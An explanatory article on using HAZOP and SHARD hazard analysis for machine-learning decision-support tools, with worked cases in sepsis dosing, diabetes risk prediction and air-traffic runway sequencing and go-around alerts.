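# Applying HAZOP to machine-learning decision-support tools

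## What is a HAZOP, and what is a machine-learning decision-support tool?

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a safety analysis in which a team examines a system piece by piece and asks how each piece could depart from what its designers intended. Chemical engineers invented it for chemical plants. Safety engineers later adapted it to software, and a few have since applied it to machine-learning decision-support tools, which advise a person making a decision, such as a doctor choosing a drug dose. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a model that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The method needs some adjustment for these tools because advice, unlike liquid flowing through a pipe, has no effect until a person acts on it.

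### The procedure in a process plant

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, dates HAZOP to the mid-1960s, when the British chemical company ICI developed it to assess and refine designs for new plant. About six people attend the meetings, including a leader who chairs and a recorder who takes the minutes. Designers explain the design. The engineers who will install it and the staff who will run and maintain it ask whether it will work in practice, and at least one expert from outside the project suggests what might go wrong. Of the safety techniques that Pumfrey surveyed, only HAZOP was strictly a team activity, and its guidelines typically spend as much space on who should attend as on the steps to follow.

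The international guide to applying HAZOP is IEC 61882, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current second edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced the 2001 edition. The responsible committee intends to leave the contents unchanged until the standard's stability date of 2028.

The team first divides the system into nodes, which the standard calls "parts". A node can be physical, such as a length of pipe, or logical, such as a step in a sequence of operations. It has to be small enough for the team to state its purpose, and nodes tend to be smaller in riskier or more complicated systems. The team then writes down each node's design intent, which is the range of behaviour the designer wants from it. IEC suggests that it can help to state this intent as an input from a source, an activity performed on that input, and an output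 to a destination. These terms describe a flow of data as easily as a flow of liquid.

The seven basic guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", and the standard adds "early", "late", "before" and "after" for time and sequence. The team combines each guideword with each property of the node, so "more" and "pressure" suggest the deviation "more pressure". The study leader usually strikes out in advance any combinations that make no sense.

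For each remaining deviation, the team identifies possible causes and consequences, taking account of existing safeguards. A deviation counts as a safety problem only if it has both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect. If it does, the team considers design changes, assesses whether they are worth their cost, and agrees who will do what. For the other deviations, the recorder notes why the design is acceptable. Some teams used to record only the hazardous deviations, but Pumfrey considers that inadequate for most studies, since only a complete record lets a later reader trace what the team considered and why it accepted the design.

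Pumfrey borrows an example from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. Hydrocarbon runs from storage through a transfer pump to a settling tank, then to a reactor. The node is the line into the tank, and its intent is to carry hydrocarbon forward at the required rate.

| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Storage has no hydrocarbon to send, or the transfer pump fails | The reactor loses its feed, and polymer forms in the heat exchanger | Ensure good communication with the storage area; install a low-level alarm on the settling tank |
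| More flow | The level control valve fails, or someone bypasses it in error | The settling tank overfills | Install a high-level alarm; check the size of the overflow; lock off the valve's bypass when it is not in use |

The guideword "reverse" gives a third deviation, hydrocarbon flowing back towards storage. Kletz's extract does not follow it up, but a team would look for a cause, such as the pump stopping while the tank is under pressure, and then for a safeguard, such as a non-return valve, which lets liquid through in only one direction. Of the five actions in the table, four rely on people talking to each other, answering an alarm or following a procedure, and only the overflow works without anyone's help.

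Pumfrey describes the results of a HAZOP as input to the design and as a framework for a later safety argument. That argument needs its own evidence, because a finished HAZOP does not prove that a plant is safe. Every gap in the description the team worked from is also a gap in the analysis. IEC therefore asks for a complete and accurate description of the system, including how it interacts with its operator or user, and for all the ways people might foreseeably misuse it.

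### From a flow of fluid to a flow of information

HAZOP appeals to people who study software because it starts from a hypothetical deviation and then asks what could cause it. Many other techniques start from the known ways a component fails, and software has no good catalogue of those. Engineers began proposing versions of HAZOP for computers in the early 1990s. Burns and Pitblado, whose proposal Pumfrey summarises, wanted three linked studies, one each for the plant, the computer that controls it, and the people, with separate guidewords for deviations in information and in human actions.

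The guidewords were a worry because it is hard to say what "reverse" means for a message. Pumfrey developed an alternative set at the University of York, mostly between 1994 and 1996 and largely in trials with British Aerospace companies. He called the result SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), although it covers the whole computer system, not just the software.

Like HAZOP, SHARD follows what moves through a system. In a plant this is fluid in a pipe, with a pressure, a temperature and a flow rate, while in a computer it is information passing from a source to a destination. Pumfrey treats each transmission as a service that delivers a specific value at a particular time. A service can therefore fail in three respects (whether it happens, when it happens and what it delivers), which five guidewords cover. The right-hand column below applies each guideword to an invented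 example, a tool that sends a recommended drug dose to a doctor's screen.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | No recommendation appears |
| Commission | Information arrives when none should | A dose appears for a patient who needs no drug |
| Early | The information arrives sooner than intended, by the clock or relative to other events | The dose appears before the latest blood result has come in |
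| Late | The information arrives later than intended, by the clock or relative to other events | The dose appears after the doctor has decided |
| Incorrect | The information has the wrong value | The dose is too high |

Pumfrey calls the fifth guideword "value", while Jia and colleagues use "incorrect". One guideword can suggest several deviations. An omission may be the loss of a whole message or of one field in it. In a regular series, it may be the loss of a single item, every third item, or everything after a certain moment. The categories also overlap. A record with a blank field can be classed as a partial omission or as an incorrect value, and Pumfrey accepts either label as long as the analysts use it consistently.

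Data differs from fluid in a way that matters a good deal for advice. A pipe runs dry when its supply stops, but some data stores keep the last value written to them, so if the program that updates the store stops, the programs that read it carry on with old data. To deal with hidden errors, early versions of SHARD split the last guideword into detectably and undetectably incorrect values. A trial on a computer-assisted braking system then showed that omissions and late messages can also be either easy or hard to detect, so Pumfrey dropped the split and gave detection and protection their own column in the worksheet. When the output goes to a human reader, the team must use this column to judge whether that reader would spot the error.

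Analysts using SHARD start from the system's outputs and work back to its inputs. A computer can contribute to a hazard only through its outputs, so if an output has no hazardous deviations, the team can pass quickly over everything that feeds only that output. This direction also suited the analysts in Pumfrey's trials better, because they found causes easier to suggest than effects and disliked leaving an effect half traced.

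In one trial of SHARD, a team of five spent two days on part of an aircraft's electronics and covered only seven flows, though they confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier, supposedly complete analysis had not described. In the braking study, two researchers spent about 300 hours in total on 73 deviations across nine flows, and repeated a lot of work as the design changed. In another trial, the analysis exposed a problem that the project's developers had discovered only in rig testing. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as the redevelopment that followed, though Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the figure. These trials don't establish how many hazards SHARD misses. Only a perfect observer could list every possible deviation, and Pumfrey expects the guidewords to leave some out.

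### Advice, and the person who acts on it

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A machine-learning decision-support tool uses such a model to give a prediction or recommendation to a person, the user, who makes the decision. Jia and colleagues contrast this with a model that replaces a clinician, such as the second of the two readers in breast cancer screening. In their sepsis workflow, the model recommends, a doctor decides and a nurse gives the drug. Outside medicine, the user might be a plant operator or an air traffic controller. Using machine learning to automate the HAZOP of a chemical plant is a different activity, in which the software analyses the plant.

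The sepsis model was trained by reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program (the "agent") takes actions in an environment and receives a reward or penalty for what follows. From these the agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state of the environment. For sepsis, the state is a set of facts and measurements about the patient, the action is a choice of doses, and the reward depends on the patient's outcome.

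Jia and colleagues define a hazard as a situation that could lead to harm if nobody controls it. A wrong dose on a screen fits that definition, but their list of clinical hazards covers only the giving of the drug (none given, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay), so they separate what the model recommends from what the patient receives. If the model recommends a sharp change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, they call this a hazardous interface failure, or in places an interface hazard, because the error crosses from the model to the clinician. The clinical hazard occurs when the patient receives the sharp change. For that to happen, the doctor has to accept the recommendation and the nurse has to act on it, so either of them could prevent it.

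The clinical hazard can also occur with a faultless model, if the infusion line kinks or a nurse miscalculates the dose. An analysis of the model alone would miss those causes, and it couldn't distinguish errors that any doctor would catch from those that would go unnoticed. Likewise, in a plant where software recommends a valve setting and an operator turns the valve, the analysis needs to cover the whole path from the data to the valve.

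The protection a user adds depends on how carefully they check the tool's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Jia and colleagues name it as one of the causes of the clinical hazard in the case where the model recommends a sharp change and the doctor goes along with it. The doctor's review therefore appears in the analysis both as a safeguard against the model's errors and as a step with its own design intent, from which a tired or trusting doctor can depart.

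The findings of such a study often go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are mandatory in Britain's defence, nuclear and railway sectors, and the National Health Service in England requires them for health IT systems. The HAZOP identifies the hazards, their causes and the controls on them, and the safety case must provide evidence that those controls work. For a decision-support tool, the stated use includes the person's role, so an argument that relies on a doctor checking every dose does not apply to the same model connected directly to an infusion pump.

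## Which decision-support tools have been studied this way?

At least three published studies apply HAZOP to a machine-learning decision-support tool. A study counts here if its analysts applied guidewords to the tool or the work around it, the tool contains a model that learned from data, and a person acts on its output. The 2021 study of sepsis dosing and a 2023 study of a tool that predicts risk in diabetes are both clinical. The third, from July 2026, comes from air traffic control.

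| Tool | What the user receives | User | Method | Published analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis dosing recommender (2021) | A recommended dose | A doctor, who decides, and a nurse, who gives the drug | HAZOP with the SHARD guidewords | Detailed |
| Diabetes risk predictor (2023) | A prediction of risk | A clinician | HAZOP | Detailed |
| Intelligent Sequence Assistant (2026) | A proposed order of landings and take-offs | An air traffic controller | HAZOP based on a task analysis | Summary and illustrative results |

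### A runway-sequencing assistant

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) helps tower controllers at a single-runway airport fit take-offs between landings by proposing an order. HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants for aviation, developed it as a prototype for Alicante Airport in Spain. Controllers have tried it in a simulator but not with real traffic. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) uses ISA as the worked example for a general method of assessing such systems, which includes a HAZOP as one step.

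ISA uses machine learning only to predict how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands, given its type, position and speed. The developers trained the model on about 1,000 hours of simulator traffic, which included roughly 10,000 landings and as many departures. A conventional optimisation program then combines these predictions with taxi times, assigned take-off times and other facts about the airport to calculate the order in which aircraft should use the runway. An error in the learned model therefore reaches the controller indirectly, through the runway order. If the model predicts that an aircraft will land a minute later than it does, the optimiser finds the best order for the wrong landing time, and that order may still look sensible on the screen.

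When ISA changes the order, the affected numbers on the controller's screen blink, a magenta box marks the change, and a short explanation appears, such as that an aircraft is approaching too fast. There is no accept or reject button. The controller accepts the change by clearing aircraft in the new order, or rejects it by clearing them in a different order, after which ISA updates the list. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. A controller who is looking out of the window for those ten seconds will miss the blinking.

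Before the HAZOP, four people spent two days on a task analysis, which set out who does what in each scenario, what they know at that point and what they decide. The HAZOP took seven people one day. Controllers took part, and the team covered normal use, the handover between shifts, and the go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing, climbs away and tries again. The recommendations covered display design and training to help controllers understand the tool's limits.

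The ISA team probably examined its three scenarios fairly broadly, because it spent only one day on them, while the SHARD trial on aircraft electronics took two days to cover seven data flows. It is also hard to tell what the guidewords contributed. Stroeve and colleagues list conditions that could disturb the operation, such as a controller who doesn't look at the display for a long time, winds or military aircraft that the training data did not include, and a sudden breakdown of ISA. They drew this list from the HAZOP, brainstorming, and preparing and running the simulator trials, but they don't say which source produced which item.

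They built two scenarios from these conditions. In one, an aircraft is waiting to depart and another is due to land first. ISA calculates that there is time for the departure to go before the landing and changes the order, but the controller is distracted by something near the runway and misses the change. When the controller looks back at the screen, the new order is briefly confusing, but the controller follows it and clears the departure. By now the arriving aircraft is too close and its pilots have to go around. This can happen even if ISA's prediction was correct when it appeared, because the advice was good for only a short time, and a wrong prediction leaves even less time.

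In the other scenario, ISA proposes letting the arriving aircraft land first, but the controller disagrees and clears the departure. The arriving aircraft may then have to go around if ISA was right, but if ISA was wrong, the controller has avoided a needless delay. Because an override can be either a mistake or a useful correction, counting how often controllers override ISA would not show whether they are checking it well.

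The developers also ran eight simulator sessions with tower controllers, which took by far the most work of any part of the assessment, an estimated 90 days for eight people. Controllers liked having an extra safety net for spotting conflicts early, but they found ISA somewhat cautious, and its explanations sometimes came too late. Stroeve and colleagues still list undetected sequencing errors as an uncertain risk. They recommend feeding deliberately wrong advice into future simulations to test whether controllers notice it, since the tool's safety depends on that.

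After the full assessment, the design team accepted several changes, including more prominent signals when the order changes, an indication of how certain ISA's output is, and occasional shifts without ISA so that controllers keep their skills. Stroeve and colleagues judged the prototype not yet ready for trials in an operational tower.

HAIKU also produced two assistants that use language, one for searching incident data at London Luton Airport and a chatbot for airport passengers. Stroeve and colleagues chose neither because both offered only low-level support and would not have tested the method much. Their framework also excludes generative AI, so the ISA study gives little indication of how well a HAZOP would work on free-text advice, where possible wrong outputs are much harder to list than wrong positions in a queue.

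### Near misses: drugs, vehicles and robots

*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) comes close to meeting the test. It applied SHARD to the care of patients who have had chest surgery, and also used machine learning. These patients can develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and mistakes in giving beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, make it harder to control. The paper shares four authors with the sepsis study, so the two are easy to confuse.

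In the beta-blocker study, though, the machine learning helps the safety analysts and gives no advice at the bedside. Experts use SHARD to describe how medication errors could arise. One learning technique then searches hospital records for factors that depend on each other, and another reconstructs the order in which staff actually did things. Jia and colleagues compare the experts' description with these results and use the differences to revise the safety case and, if necessary, the care procedures. They point out that analysts describe work as they imagine it, while staff constantly adapt to circumstances that no description covers.

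The same check would be useful for a decision-support tool. A hospital that used a dosing recommender could record what the model recommended, what the doctor prescribed and what the patient received. It could then compare this record with the HAZOP to see which deviations had occurred and whether doctors had caught them.

Engineers have also applied HAZOP-like methods to self-driving vehicles and underwater robots. These machines act on their own outputs, so they have no equivalent of the doctor who receives a recommendation and may or may not check it.

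### SafeOPS: the right kind of tool, a different method

SafeOPS, a European research project, developed a tool that uses a learned model to predict go-arounds for tower controllers, who act on its output. The project's safety analysts did not use HAZOP, but they ran into a problem that any HAZOP of an alerting tool would have to deal with.

A go-around is routine and usually safe. It becomes difficult at a busy airport if another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway and the two flight paths cross. The pilots may be too busy flying to tell the controller for several tens of seconds. SafeOPS was intended to give the controller time to prepare by sending a warning while the aircraft was still a few miles out.

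Abate and Humm (2022), in *Integrated risk framework*, assessed the tool with the Accident-Incident Model from Eurocontrol, a European air traffic management organisation. The model has a template for each type of accident. Each template shows the barriers that prevent that accident, such as the controller's check that the runway is clear, and a tree of possible causes for each barrier's failure.

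Logic gates connect the causes. If a barrier fails only when both B and C fail, the gate is an AND gate and the probability of failure is P(B) × P(C). If either failure is enough, it is an OR gate and the probability is 1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)). If each cause has a 1% chance, the probability is 0.01% with the AND gate and about 2% with the OR gate.

These formulas assume that the causes are independent, which is doubtful for an advisory tool. Abate and Humm added two causes to the runway template, a misleading prediction and a controller who misjudges the situation because of it. A single false alert could produce both. Abate and Humm did not assign probabilities to these causes, but anyone who does will need to account for the dependence between them.

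A HAZOP starts from possible deviations, but Abate and Humm started from known accidents and looked for places where the tool would affect the existing barriers. Their approach assumes that the templates are complete, but they found that none covered an aircraft that runs off the runway because a controller has cancelled its take-off, so they drew one up.

| Accident | The controller's barrier | Expected effect of the predictions |
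|---|---|---|
| Collision on the runway | Keeping the runway clear | Slightly better awareness, but a false alert could encourage an unsafe clearance |
| Mid-air collision | Keeping aircraft apart | More time to plan for a go-around |
| Encounter with another aircraft's wake | Allowing enough space behind heavier aircraft | More time, and a chance to hold back a departure |
| Flight into terrain | Directing aircraft away from obstacles | Little or none at the two airports in the study |
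| Running off the runway | Managing take-offs | A controller might cancel a take-off too late, though the controllers thought this very unlikely |

The evidence for these effects is the opinion of a few controllers. Abate and Humm discussed the templates at two workshops in April and May 2022, one for each airport. Their report gives the number of controllers as four in the main text and five in the appendix. Two other controllers then reviewed the results and answered a questionnaire with a 1-to-7 scale. None of them had used the tool in live traffic, because it was not mature enough.

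Both respondents thought the tool unlikely to mislead them, with scores of 1 and 2 for runway management. They agreed less about its benefits. Abate and Humm list extra time among the tool's main advantages, but one respondent expected a minor reduction in available time for every function in the questionnaire. The other wrote that planning actively for a predicted go-around takes more effort than keeping a loose plan B in mind, and that a false alert would waste this effort. This respondent also suggested that a controller who gives early instructions for a possible go-around might influence the pilots' decision to make one, a possibility missing from the templates.

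### When a controller treats a forecast as a fact

The main unwanted effect that Abate and Humm found was that a controller might treat a probabilistic forecast as certain. For example, the screen might show that an approaching aircraft will go around, so the controller lets another aircraft cross the runway. If the forecast is wrong, the first aircraft will continue its landing with the second in its path.

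The controllers considered this almost impossible. They are trained never to base a clearance on an assumption, and they would not clear a second aircraft onto a runway after clearing the first to land. That is a good reason to think the hazard is rare, but it describes how controllers are supposed to behave, and the project had no observations of controllers who had worked with the tool for months.

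Controllers' stated responses also changed somewhat from one discussion to another. *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) reports eleven earlier workshops in which controllers went through their tasks with and without predictions. Cancelling a take-off was then one of the possible responses to an alert, but in the later workshops controllers said they would hardly ever do this to an aircraft already rolling down the runway. In the earlier workshops they also said they might hold back a departure even if the tool gave a go-around a probability of 50% or less. This is cautious, but it means a weak forecast and a strong one could lead to the same action.

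The design encourages controllers to treat the forecast as a fact. Controllers said they had no time to interpret a probability such as 60% and would rather have an alert only when a go-around was almost certain, so the developers set a high threshold. Abate and Humm also propose guidelines reminding controllers that an alert does not guarantee a go-around. Controllers are therefore supposed to trust the alert enough to use it quickly but not enough to rely on it, and a busy controller could easily forget the difference.

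### What no alert means

Because the threshold is high, about 90% of the tool's alerts are correct (its precision), but it predicts only about 20% of all go-arounds (its recall). For every 100 go-arounds, the tool gives about 22 alerts, of which 20 are correct and 2 are false. The other 80 go-arounds happen without an alert.

The controller therefore learns very little from the absence of an alert. At the two airports, pilots go around in about 35 of every 10,000 approaches. At the airport where recall was 21%, Humm and Abate calculate that 28 of every 10,000 approaches without an alert still end in a go-around. At the other airport, where recall was 43%, the figure was about 20 of every 10,000.

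At the airport with the lower recall, the tool is right 99.72% of the time when it gives no alert, in effect predicting a landing. Presenting the result this way could easily give false reassurance, because almost every aircraft lands and a tool that never gave an alert would be right 99.65% of the time.

Even Humm and Abate confuse false alerts with missed go-arounds. They write that for every 8 go-arounds the tool correctly identifies, one approach labelled as a landing will go around. That describes a missed go-around, but the error they are counting is a false alert. By their own figures, the airport with the lower recall has 27 or 28 missed go-arounds for every 7 or 8 correct alerts. If people assessing the tool can confuse the two errors in a written report, a controller with only seconds to act could too.

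Abate and Humm recognised the danger that a controller might take the lack of an alert as confirmation that the aircraft will land, and so not prepare for a go-around. All five controllers they asked said they would always prepare for one anyway, and the proposed guidelines forbid using the tool to predict landings.

They also expect this risk to grow if the tool gets better at finding go-arounds. Four in five now arrive without warning, so controllers would keep learning from experience not to wait for an alert. If nine in ten came with a warning, controllers could reasonably come to expect one, and the tenth would surprise them more than any go-around does today. Better recall would still prevent some problems, but developers could not assume that the benefit would increase in proportion.

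In SHARD, a missing alert is an omission. Analysts normally look for the fault that caused an omission, such as a broken connection, but SafeOPS omits four out of five alerts while working as its developers intended. A HAZOP team would first have to decide whether the tool's purpose is to warn of every go-around or only of those it can predict with confidence. If its purpose is to warn only of those it can predict with confidence, most missed go-arounds are not deviations from the intent, and a team that applied the guidewords mechanically might never discuss them.

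### Trying the alerts in a simulator

The project also tested how controllers would respond to an alert. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, by Beller, Özer and colleagues, describes a simple simulation run with five controllers between June and August 2022. One aircraft was approaching the runway while another waited to take off in front of it. Alerts appeared when the approaching aircraft was 6, 4 or 2 nautical miles from the runway. The researchers programmed the alerts in advance, so the experiment tested the controllers' tactics and not the model.

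The recall figures below come from a separate test of the model, using records of 227,044 approaches to Munich.

| Distance from runway | Go-arounds predicted | Response to a correct alert | Response to a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 8% | The controller holds back the departure, which misses its slot, and the aircraft stay well apart | The controller holds back the departure for nothing |
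| 4 nautical miles | 21% | The controller keeps the departing aircraft on the runway and orders the other to go around, and they stay well apart | The controller gives the same orders, and an aircraft that would have landed has to go around |
| 2 nautical miles | 34% | The departure already has its clearance, so the alert changes nothing | The alert changes nothing |

The model finds most go-arounds at 2 miles, when the controllers could no longer use the information. The alerts that helped came at 4 or 6 miles, where the model finds about a fifth of go-arounds or fewer.

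A correct early alert made a clear difference. In the comparison run without a prediction, the aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other horizontally while less than 300 metres apart in height. The rules require them to be either 3 miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart in height. With an alert at 4 miles, they were more than 1,000 metres apart in height whenever they were within 3 miles of each other. The controller also had to give only four instructions instead of six.

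The false alert at 4 miles causes the go-around it predicts. The controller expects the approaching aircraft to go around and so keeps the departing one on the runway. The runway is then blocked, and the controller has to order the go-around. If an airport judged the tool by comparing its alerts with what happened next, it would count this false alert as correct, and the tool's precision would appear to improve as soon as controllers started acting on its alerts. A fair check would need to estimate which aircraft would have landed if nobody had intervened, perhaps by running the tool for a while without showing controllers its alerts.

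Beller and colleagues left out go-arounds that the tool fails to predict, assuming that these would unfold as they do today. That assumption holds only if controllers with the tool remain as ready for a surprise as controllers without it. The simulation could not test this, and Abate and Humm raised the same doubt about the missing alert.

*From Prediction to Decision Support*, the project's closing summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, concludes that the predictions improve safety in complicated go-arounds and that the capacity lost to false alerts is negligible compared with the expected overall growth in capacity. The simulation supports the safety claim only for correct alerts in one traffic situation with fixed settings. It does not support a claim about the tool as a whole, because the researchers left out the group that includes most of the go-arounds controllers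 would face. Correct alerts did not increase capacity in the simulation, so any growth would have to come from another source.

### Why most of the detailed work is clinical

Two of the three studies that meet the test are clinical, but three studies are too few to read much into that proportion. One plausible reason medicine has produced the more detailed analyses is that people who knew the method had a clinical partner with suitable problems. Jia works at the University of York, where SHARD began, and Lawton works at a hospital in nearby Bradford.

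Developers supplying England's health service also have a practical reason to do this kind of analysis. Two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them, require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, with a qualified clinician overseeing the work. Neither requires HAZOP, but teams need a way to find the hazards, causes and controls they must record, and a HAZOP worksheet already has columns for all three.

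Separate standards make particular sense for decision support because a hazard analysis by the manufacturer or the hospital alone would leave out something the other knows. The manufacturer is well placed to study how the model goes wrong, while the hospital knows how many patients will be assigned to the doctor who is supposed to check each recommendation.

Aviation researchers have had less opportunity to study such tools in use. According to Stroeve and colleagues, air traffic control rooms and cockpits do not yet use AI-based systems, except for less critical jobs such as improving weather forecasts. Aviation also has its own well-established methods. The SafeOPS team reviewed existing risk models before choosing Eurocontrol's, and HAZOP is one of fifteen methods in the toolbox that Stroeve and colleagues describe. Aviation researchers have therefore done more hazard analysis on tools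 that advise a person than a count of HAZOPs would suggest.

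## How did the analysts choose nodes and state the design intent?

The two detailed clinical studies chose different kinds of nodes. The sepsis study used steps in a patient's care, so its analysis continues past the model to the doctor, the nurse and the patient. The diabetes study used types of information in the training data, such as body mass index, so its analysis ends once the developers have trained the model. Both teams also needed to know what each node was supposed to do, which is harder to state for a recommended dose than for liquid in a pipe.

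### Steps in the care of a patient with sepsis

The sepsis team had to write a workflow before it could analyse one. The fullest account is in a doctoral thesis by Jia (2021), *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, which reports that clinical pathways are often loosely defined, rest on unstated assumptions and exist in several published versions for the same condition. The team started from published screening criteria and treatment protocols, added the model, and allowed hospitals to substitute their own protocols. The workflow has five main steps:

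1. Staff screen the patient. They suspect sepsis if the early warning score is above 3 and the patient has at least one "red flag", such as a newly altered mental state.
2. A doctor recommends initial doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor.
3. The model recommends doses for the same patient.
4. The doctor sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision.
5. A nurse gives the drugs, usually adjusting them at the bedside within the doctor's general instructions.

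The team split the model's step into entering the patient's data, processing it and recommending a dose. Each of these activities has its own published table, as do the doctor's final decision and the nurse's work. The team made no table for screening, and it marked the doctor's first recommendation "not considered" wherever that came up.

For each activity, the team recorded the deviations that could come in from the previous step, those that could begin within the activity, and those it could pass on. A deviation can change type as it moves between steps. Suppose someone enters text where the program expects a number. This incorrect input crashes the model, which then recommends nothing, and that is an omission. The doctor waits for the recommendation and decides late, so the patient gets the drug late.

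The team also drew a larger node around the model's three activities to see what could go wrong at the boundary with the doctor. Jia and colleagues derived their requirements for the model from that boundary.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant did the analysis. None was a nurse, although the last node is a step that a nurse carries out. Jia and colleagues say that front-line staff should help design such workflows. A nurse might well have described the intent of that last step differently, because "give the dose the doctor decided" leaves out the bedside adjustments.

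### Why the doctor commits to a dose first

Most advisory systems in healthcare show their recommendation first, and the clinician accepts or changes it. In the sepsis workflow, the doctor names a dose before seeing the model's, so that a later trial can measure how much the model influences doctors. Without that initial choice, the trial could not distinguish a doctor who gave in to the model from one who already intended to choose the same dose.

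Jia proposes comparing the accuracy of doctors' decisions before and after the advice. This could reveal "negative consultations", in which the doctor changes a correct decision to an incorrect one. If trials gave people enough confidence in the model, the hospital could stop asking doctors to commit to a decision before seeing the advice, and use the model like any other advisory system. The early commitment is therefore mainly a way to measure automation bias, and it may or may not also reduce that bias.

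Dropping the step would change the system that the team analysed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies SHARD to a robot used in breast imaging, warns that an analysis can lose much of its value if the finished system differs from the design or from the analysts' understanding of it. In the sepsis study, the effect of the change would be hard to predict because the team never examined the doctor's first recommendation. For example, it did not consider that a busy doctor might look at the model's dose before entering their own. The trial would then record the two matching doses as independent opinions, and automation bias would appear to be absent.

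### Types of information in the training data

The diabetes tool predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of hypertension (high blood pressure), for example in the next six months. *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety of AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) describes how a clinician would use it. The tool takes the patient's most recent data and gives a prediction with an explanation. The clinician also talks to the patient, then decides whether and how to intervene, since the tool does not recommend a treatment. Slides on the same work, *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor* (Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023), call the prediction an "independent second opinion".

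The team wanted to know how flaws in the training data might make the tool unsafe, so it examined the flow of data into training, one feature at a time, instead of using those steps as nodes. A feature is a type of recorded information, such as body mass index (BMI). This choice also affected the guidewords. The team used the traditional HAZOP set instead of SHARD's because it was interested in quantities of data, and "more" and "less" are easier to apply to thousands of records than to a single message.

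The data came from a large database of health records in Bradford. It had over 42,000 rows, each for one patient visit, and over 14,000 features. The team found a meaning for eight of its guideword entries, so applying them to every feature would have produced more than 112,000 deviations. Discussing each for one minute would have taken over 1,800 hours of meetings. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this rapid growth in the number of deviations as a general weakness of HAZOP, and adds that the results become questionable if the boundary of the study is too wide or poorly defined.

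Ryan Conmy and colleagues first kept only the 20 most frequently recorded features related to type 2 diabetes, then removed duplicate and mistyped records. Typically, more than half the values for a feature were missing. They filled these in by bag imputation, which uses machine learning to predict each missing value. After scaling all the features to a range of 0 to 1, they trained several kinds of model and combined them.

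The team then ranked the 20 features by importance, meaning how much weight each carried in the prediction. BMI ranked first, and the published extract of the HAZOP covers only BMI. The team also checked whether the features were clinically plausible.

### What that order of work could hide

A feature can be frequent simply because it is cheap or routine to record. A test that doctors order only when they are worried about a patient would be rare in the database, but its result might be very informative. The first cut would remove it before anyone measured its importance. Ryan Conmy and colleagues accept that training on many more features might reveal a pattern nobody had considered.

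A more awkward problem is that the ranking comes from a model trained on the same data whose flaws the team is trying to find. Suppose a feature is a strong sign of hypertension in one ethnic group, but the database contains few patients from that group. The model will learn little from the feature and will probably rank it low, so a team working down from the top may never reach it and may miss the flaw in the data.

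Filling the gaps before training can also remove information. The team's clinical expert pointed out that a missing result may itself be a warning sign, for example if a patient was too ill with something else to attend the clinic. Or it may reflect poor record-keeping, and the team saw no easy way to tell the two apart. But once the software has inserted a plausible value, the model can't learn from the gap unless the developers add a separate feature marking it.

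Some of the 20 features may also be consequences of hypertension rather than early signs of it. Such a feature could rank highly because many patients in the records already had hypertension, yet be of little use for a patient who has not developed it. A plausibility check might not catch this, because a consequence of hypertension would plausibly appear alongside it.

The shortcut is still reasonable, because nobody could hold a HAZOP on 14,000 features. A team could reduce the risk by asking clinicians before any training which features they expect to matter, then investigating any that the first cut removed or that ranked surprisingly low.

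### Where each analysis stops

Each study covers briefly what the other examines in detail. In the sepsis tables, "training data not appropriate" is one line in a list of reasons why the model might recommend a bad dose. The whole diabetes analysis in effect expands on that line. It can show, for example, that a database with few patients from an ethnic group could produce a model that performs badly for that group. A team looking only at workflow steps would probably miss this.

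The sepsis study has separate nodes for the doctor's decision and the nurse's work. The diabetes study has no node for the clinician. Instead, all six rows of the published extract list the clinician's conversation with the patient as a mitigation. Ryan Conmy and colleagues include this mitigation to emphasise that the clinician has other sources of information and does not rely on the prediction alone.

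That is true of the workflow as they designed it, but the analysis does not test whether the conversation would serve its purpose. If the conversation were a node, the team would have to write down its intent, perhaps to find out what the records do not contain and weigh it against the prediction. The team would then use the guidewords to identify obvious ways it could fail, such as the clinician having no time for the conversation, holding it after making up their mind, or asking only about things that fit the prediction.

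Even a good conversation can't reveal every flaw in the training data. A patient can mention recent weight loss, which would help if the BMI on record is out of date, but they can't tell the clinician that the database contained too few people like them, and the clinician would have no reason to suspect it.

The diabetes analysis also leaves out the data the tool receives when a clinician uses it. Ryan Conmy and colleagues suggest a similar study of that data, to cover cases such as a patient record with no BMI. The sepsis team had already analysed the equivalent step, where staff might enter the wrong patient's results or use the wrong units.

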